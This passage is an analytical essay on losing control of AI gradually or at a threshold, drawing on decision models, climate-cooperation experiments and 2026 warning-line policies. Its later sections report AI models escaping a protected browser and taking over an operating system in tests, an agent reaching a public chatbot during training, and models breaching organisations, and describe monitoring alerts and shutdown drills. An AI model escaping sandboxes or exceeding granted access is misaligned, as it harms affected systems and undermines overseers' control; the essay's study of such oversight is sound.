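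They suggest that such beliefs might explain why Sweden had looser Covid rules than Finland and Norway despite similar values and hospitals. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, thought that nobody could contain the virus and that lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. But this explanation fits their results only loosely, because in the simulation with a lockdown, a planner who thinks it is probably too late locks down harder, and Sweden did the opposite. The three countries may simply have disagreed about how well lockdowns worked.

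For AI, M depends on what a loss of control would be like. If it would kill everyone no matter how many services AI ran, M would be close to zero. If survival would depend on food stocks, spare generators and doctors who can work without AI, each further step towards dependence on AI could do a lot of harm, even after it was too late to keep control.

### Never finding out

In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) assume that crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from zero to a fixed level, and that nobody observes the crossing. They also assume that people cannot undo past actions or soften the catastrophe, which ends all further benefits.

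In one numerical example, there is a 90% chance that the threshold has already been crossed. Otherwise, it lies ahead at a known point, where total activity reaches 10. A planner who ignored the future would choose an activity level of 2, and one who was sure that the threshold lay ahead would start at about 0.59. The uncertain planner starts at about 1.85, almost as high as the planner who ignores the future, because caution is probably pointless.

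This changes quickly if no catastrophe arrives. In this example, crossing the threshold would usually lead to catastrophe within a year or two (reading the model's unit of time as a year), so after five years without one, the chance that the planner has already crossed it has dropped from 90% to about 6%. From then until total activity reaches 10, this planner acts more cautiously than the one who was sure all along. Guillouet and Martimort explain that survival is good news, which gives the planner more to protect. The planner's bold start also contributes, because it used up much of the room that was left.

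If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range, the planner becomes less cautious again near the far end of that range, where it has almost certainly already crossed the threshold. The effect is similar in the example with only two possible locations, but it amounts to only about a millionth of the planner's maximum activity.

In both models, a high chance of being too late can make recklessness rational if people can do nothing about the consequences. Both models also assume that a crossing cannot be undone. That may be true of a melting ice sheet, but people might later find a new way to regain control of an AI system. This possibility is a further reason for caution, because a country that takes fewer risky steps in the meantime will have less to repair.

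### The self-torturer

All these models contain a threshold, but gradual erosion of control may not have one. People can then go wrong even if they know exactly what each step does. In the standard example, from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

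White (2017) explains that the man cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up one and take the money. At 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to switch the device off. He therefore prefers each setting to the one below it, yet prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

This puzzle is like the earlier one about the heap of sand, but it concerns what to do rather than what to call something. Even if everyone agreed on what "too much pain" means, the man would still need a reason to stop at one setting instead of the next.

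The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). Andreou argued that even a single person or a perfectly united group could damage the environment this way, because each bit of pollution has a negligible effect and brings some benefit. People often blame such damage on conflicts of interest, as when each factory gains from polluting a river they all share. If Andreou is right, ending competition between companies and countries would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a world government with no rivals could still hand over one more task to AI every week.

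University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives a related example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The drive does no meaningful harm to the climate by itself. The article adds that the reasons for choosing a particular limit are usually too vague to rule out going slightly over it.

### Two hundred small steps

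Suppose a government considers 200 proposals to automate part of its work. The chance of regaining control starts at 100%, and each proposal would lower it by half a percentage point. That loss is too small to measure, so officials who review the proposals one at a time treat it as zero. They approve all 200, and the chance falls to 0%.

A cumulative budget prevents this. The government might cap the total loss at 20 percentage points, which allows 40 of the 200 proposals. Officials then have to decide which 40 are the most useful, which they would not have to do if they reviewed each proposal alone. They can also regain some of the budget, for instance by training staff to do a job without AI.

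There is no good reason to set the budget at 20 points rather than 20.5, which would work almost as well. But a government that raises the budget for that reason once has no reason to refuse the next increase, and if it never refuses, the budget no longer sets a limit.

The government must also compare the present with a fixed starting point. Quinn's self-torturer can do this because each week he may try all the settings before the dial returns to its previous position. He can feel how much worse setting 400 is than setting 0. A government cannot revisit the past, but it can keep records of how well its staff managed without AI.

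Adding up the steps can still underestimate the loss, because each backup matters more once the others are gone. Suppose a hospital could work without AI by relying either on paper records or on experienced staff. Each backup has an independent 90% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 99%. Dropping either one lowers that chance by 9 points. If two departments each drop a different backup, assuming that the other remains, their reported losses add up to 18 points, but the real loss is 99. A budget works only if somebody checks the combined effect as well as the sum.

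### Is there really a puzzle?

Some philosophers reply that the self-torturer wrongly treats harm he cannot notice as no harm at all. If setting 1,000 is much worse than setting 0, at least some of the steps between them must make him worse off, whether or not he can feel it. If he would pay more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so some steps are not worth the money he gets for them.

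The same is true of the 200 proposals. Suppose each proposal gains 1 and the whole of recoverability is worth 1,000, so the half a percentage point that each proposal removes is worth 5. Officials who count this loss would reject every proposal even without a budget. If recoverability were worth only 100, each proposal would lose 0.5 and gain 1, so it would make sense to approve them all, and a budget of 20 points would be too strict.

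There is also probably a sensible place to stop, because the first gains are usually the largest. An extra $10,000 might pay off a debt for someone with little money, but it hardly matters to someone who already has almost $10 million. Suppose the first proposal has a benefit of almost 2, the benefit falls evenly to zero by the 200th, and each proposal does 1 unit of harm by reducing recoverability. The government does best by stopping after about 100 proposals, for a net benefit of about 50. Approving all 200 would leave it slightly worse off than approving none.

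This reply works if each step does a real amount of harm and people can estimate it. That is debatable for Quinn's man, since it is odd to say that a pain has grown when the person in pain cannot tell. Recoverability is a chance of success, which can fall without anyone noticing, so the reply is stronger for AI than for the original puzzle. In practice, however, nobody can estimate a drop of half a percentage point, and officials may find it easier to say how much risk they will accept overall than how much harm each step does.

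A different reply is that the man should go all the way to 1,000, because he prefers each new setting to the one before. But he would then gladly pay everything he had earned to return to the start, which suggests something has gone wrong. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

### Mistaking a slope for a cliff

The budget suits a gradual loss, where every step reduces the ability to regain control. If there is a threshold, most steps have no effect on that ability, but one removes almost all of it. Is it worse to assume a threshold when the loss is gradual, or to assume a gradual loss when there is a threshold?

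In the earlier example, the chance of regaining control falls from 95% to 5% over ten years, either by nine percentage points every year or all at once at the end of year six. People choose one date within the ten years to try to regain control. Success is worth 100, and each year of delay also has some value because they keep the benefits of AI for longer.

If a year of delay is worth 3, people on the slope should act immediately, because they lose 9 for each year they wait. People at the cliff should wait until just before the end of year six. People who mistake a slope for a cliff and wait that long end up 36 worse off than if they had acted immediately, while people who mistake a cliff for a slope and act immediately end up only 18 worse off than if they had waited.

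If a year of delay is worth 12, people should wait the full ten years when the ability to regain control declines gradually. Someone who waits that long when the decline is sudden passes the threshold and loses 42, whereas someone who mistakes a gradual decline for a sudden one loses 12.

| Mistake | Loss if a year of delay is worth 3 | Loss if a year of delay is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a slope as a cliff | 36 | 12 |
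| Treating a cliff as a slope | 18 | 42 |

So which mistake is worse depends on how large AI's benefits are. When the benefits are modest, the main danger is waiting for a threshold that does not exist while the chance of recovery falls. When the benefits are large, people have a good reason to accept a gradual loss, and the main danger is that the loss will be sudden. Someone who thinks gradual and sudden loss equally likely should act immediately if the benefits are modest and just before the end of year six if they are large.

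This comparison assumes that people know when the cliff would come. If they have no idea, a single attempt can have the same chance of success in both situations, as explained earlier, and the best date for it is then the same.

### Giving up too early and relaxing too soon

People who think of the threshold as a cliff may become fatalistic once they believe they have gone over it. Liski and Salanié's model includes an extreme case, a carbon budget in which every tonne of emissions is equally useful and cutting emissions does little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe. If it is likely enough that the catastrophe is already coming, the best policy in this case is to emit as much as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

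That conclusion requires all of those assumptions, not just a belief that it is probably too late. Suppose people are 80% sure that they can no longer regain control of an AI system. If they are wrong, an attempt has a 60% chance of success, and success is worth 100. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, so they should make it if its drawbacks amount to 5 on the same scale. They would have to be about 92% sure before giving up made sense. Most of Russell's acquaintances think researchers can no longer solve the problem in time, but even if they are right, they could still have good reason to keep trying.

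The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI's spread is safe because it has gone on for years without a catastrophe. How strongly those years suggest safety depends on how soon a catastrophe would follow a crossing. In the example of the ten services, a crossing had a 20% chance each year of leading to catastrophe, so ten years without one lowered the chance of being too late from 33% to 5%. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the same ten years lower the figure from 39% to 35%, and a country could be past the point of no return for a generation without any sign of it.

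Quiet years are a poor reason to take more risks, even when they are good evidence of safety. In Guillouet and Martimort's example, surviving so far makes the planner more careful, because there is probably still something to lose. Real governments may instead repeatedly tighten and loosen their policies. Tankov (2025) modelled climate policy for people who can detect the crossing of a tipping point only through unreliable measurements and are reluctant to cut emissions until they believe it has happened. The best policy given these preferences alternates between strong and weak periods as public perception of the danger changes.

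A government that expects its successors to misjudge the danger could limit what they may do. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) found that caps on early actions can improve welfare when the people in charge hold biased beliefs.

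## Do fixed warning lines help when the danger has no clear edge?

A cap on early actions is one kind of warning line, a measurable condition set in advance that triggers a fixed response. The legal alcohol limit for drivers in many countries is another. The risk of a crash rises smoothly with every drink, with no jump at the limit, but police can test whether a driver is over it. The law does not leave drivers to decide whether they are fit to drive, partly because alcohol impairs their judgement.

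A company deciding whether to continue with a powerful AI system can face a similar problem, because the temptation to explain away a danger is greatest when profits are largest. If the company decides case by case, it can drift through many steps that each look harmless, like the government with its 200 proposals. A fixed line also lets rival companies agree to stop at a certain test score, even if they disagree about how dangerous a model is.

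Critics object that any exact line is arbitrary, that companies can game it or move it, and that it may miss a slow decline. Arbitrariness is the least serious of these problems. An alcohol limit can keep drunk drivers off the road whether it is set at 0.05% or 0.08%, as long as drivers can't adjust it themselves.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Experiments on climate cooperation show how much a known threshold can help. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. The chips stood for emissions cuts, although the students did not know this. Before buying, each student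 proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

Half of the groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference.

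The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards. All 20 suffered the loss. They had proposed targets of about 167 chips on average, compared with 150 in the groups with a known threshold, but they bought only about 79.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is unknown and the total is between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Each member also gets the usual €0.05 from the chip, for a total of €0.20. The whole group gains €2 from an expensive chip, but the student who buys it pays €1 and gets back only €0.20.

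How much uncertainty is too much? Suppose the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, and everyone is buying enough to reach the top of the range. A student who buys one chip fewer gains €0.95 but raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if

15/w ≥ 0.95

so w can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each.

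| Possible thresholds | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 (the rest had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. Better forecasts of a danger may therefore do little to improve cooperation until they become very precise. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows.

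Groups made even less effort when the danger had no threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, some groups lost only the usual €0.05 per member for each chip they did not buy. They bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was unknown and 151 when it was known. The groups without a threshold had less to gain from buying, since their best total was 100 chips, but they still bought only about half of that.

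### Would a line for AI work the same way?

The experiments give less support for drawing a line for AI than they seem to, because the line would be a rule rather than a real danger like the students' threshold. Barrett, who developed the theory behind the experiments, wrote that with a known threshold "nature herself enforces an agreement". If AI companies agree to stop at a score of 70 and one reaches 71, nothing happens to it unless somebody punishes it.

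When the danger has no clear edge, a penalty can provide the incentive to cooperate that a clear edge would. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a student who buys only the ten cheap chips while everyone else buys all 20 ends up €8 better off. A fine of slightly more than €8 for anyone who buys fewer than 20 would remove that incentive. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same approach for real treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments could similarly refuse to sell advanced computer chips to developers that cross an agreed line.

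AI companies also differ from the students in ways that could help or hurt. They deal with one another for years, so they can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating, whereas each group of students played for money only once. But the students all faced the same loss, knew the odds and saw afterwards what everyone had bought. AI companies disagree about whether a threshold exists, may hope to gain more than their rivals by crossing it, and can hide much of what they train.

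In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. If the experimental results apply here, enforcement matters more than exactly where governments set the limits.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI has had its own warning lines since it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model reaches "Critical", the highest level for hacking, if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

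On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the model broke out of a well-protected browser in further tests and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results led OpenAI to place Astra at the Critical level, which no model had reached before.

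In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra and reserve its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Crossing the line therefore required stronger safeguards but did not require OpenAI to stop. Whether that is enough depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for the previous model, so other protections have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI itself wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the safeguards good enough.

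In August, the line stopped some work before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous. But it measures only what a model can do, and a model below the Critical level could still be very hard to remove if a country's hospitals depended on it.

### Which pauses followed a line?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026, but only one of these decisions clearly followed from a line set in advance.

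| What the company held back | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet | July | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: work on Astra without the stricter security | From 7 August | The Critical line |
| OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Announced 18 August | Both the attack and the Critical line |
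| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Announced 31 August | Probably its models' breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Security incidents, according to press reports |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | November to January | Neither, according to Anthropic |

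OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both reasons for the August training pause. For September, it mentions only safety and security work. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links that month's pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

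OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that every model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review resembles a warning line, but requiring "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" leaves more to judgement than requiring a test score would.

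Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. So a company can pause without having promised to, but a rival that would pause only if Anthropic did could not have counted on this delay. The rival also cannot predict when the delay will end, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if it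 was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

### When does an incident become an emergency?

Governments have even less guidance. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found no consistent approach across companies' safety frameworks. They recommended that developers write down when and how to escalate, and practise doing so regularly.

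OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its own research. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends an alert of the highest priority to the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before the rule existed, the staff on call let the test continue after an alert.

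This addresses the gap inside one company, but it does not specify when a government should cut the power to a data centre or who should give the order.

### A common line for several companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a line based on perplexity that all leading developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

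He suggests that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The scores fall fairly smoothly while important abilities appear unexpectedly, so developers would be setting an exact limit without anyone knowing where the danger begins.

A practical problem with the measure is that companies divide the same text differently into tokens, the pieces in which models read it. If a sentence contains 12 units of uncertainty in total, a model that splits it into 10 tokens scores 1.2 per token, while an equally good model that splits it into 15 scores 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for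 this is not hard.

Progress that the score does not measure is harder to deal with. Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A commenter under Davidmanheim's post added that a developer could deliberately worsen the score while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, but agreed that limiting only the first stage of training would not be enough.

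The commenter preferred a cap on computing power, which is easier to define, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity a better basis than computing power alone for this reason. A rule could also combine several measures and count a model as over the line if it crosses the limit on any of them.

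Someone outside the companies would have to check the scores. OpenAI calculated its published figures from internal code that outsiders do not have. A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed a series of capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future* but gave no number for any of them. They complained that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. As InfoCom notes, they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

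Altman and Brockman also want the limits to change as safety techniques improve. This is reasonable because a line based on old knowledge may be too strict or too lax. But a company can find a reason to move a line that its newest model is about to cross. One remedy is to delay each change by a year, so that it comes too late for the model that prompted it.

### Lines beyond the reach of the tests

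A warning line is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A warning line at a time horizon of eight hours would therefore be usable, but a line at 40 hours, a normal working week, would not, because METR could not reliably distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 60. If the time horizon doubled every four months, a model series that reached 16 hours today would cross the 40-hour line in a little over five months. METR would need harder tasks by then to detect the crossing.

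OpenAI had the same problem with Astra, which scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

Developers can define the line so that a model counts as over it as soon as tests can no longer show that it is below. OpenAI treated Astra this way on 7 August. This rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it gives developers a reason to build better tests before they need them.

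### What would a line for gradual erosion measure?

A warning line for gradual erosion has to be based on what people can still do without AI. People can lose these skills while the models stay the same, and better tests of AI will not help in that case. The most direct way to measure the skills is a regular drill in which a hospital, bank or tax office runs without AI for a few days.

Officials would have to decide beforehand what counts as failing. A hospital might pass if, for three days without AI, it treats at least 85% of its usual number of patients and makes serious mistakes no more often than it did in a fixed base year. Both conditions matter because a hospital could treat enough patients by being careless, or avoid mistakes by turning patients away.

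The 85% should come from how long a repair would take. Suppose the lowest acceptable level is 60%, the hospital loses five percentage points of capacity a year, and training enough new doctors takes four years. Since a hospital can fall below the line just after one annual drill, up to a year may pass before the next drill reveals it. The line then has to be

60 + 5 × (4 + 1) = 85%

A failed drill should trigger training, hiring and a halt to further automation. Waiting until the hospital reached 60% would leave it below the acceptable level for years while it trained new staff.

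Results will also vary by luck. If 100 hospitals are all in good shape and each has a 10% chance of a bad drill, about ten will fail every year anyway. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce that to about one, if the failures are independent. But it would add a year of delay, so the line would have to rise to 90%.

Managers can also game drills by choosing a quiet week, calling in retired doctors or postponing difficult operations, so an outside inspector should pick the date and announce it late. Hospitals would have less reason to cheat if they received money for training after failing, instead of a fine.

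Switching off the AI may endanger patients, as some managers will argue, so the inspector could begin with simulated cases or keep the AI on standby. But a hospital has already failed the test if it cannot safely work without AI for even a day.

Drills in single hospitals would not reveal the strain of a nationwide shutdown, so a country would occasionally need to test a whole region. Leaders would also learn from these tests whether the harm from an emergency shutdown is manageable, which Gruetzemacher expects to affect their willingness to order one.

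Even a perfect result would not show that people could regain control from a misaligned AI, because the AI in a drill does not resist. It also would not show that anybody would order a shutdown. Governments could test this separately by presenting ministers with a realistic alarm and timing how long they take to authorise one. If the plan assumes a decision within six hours and the ministers are still arguing after two days, the country has failed that test, even if its hospitals did well.
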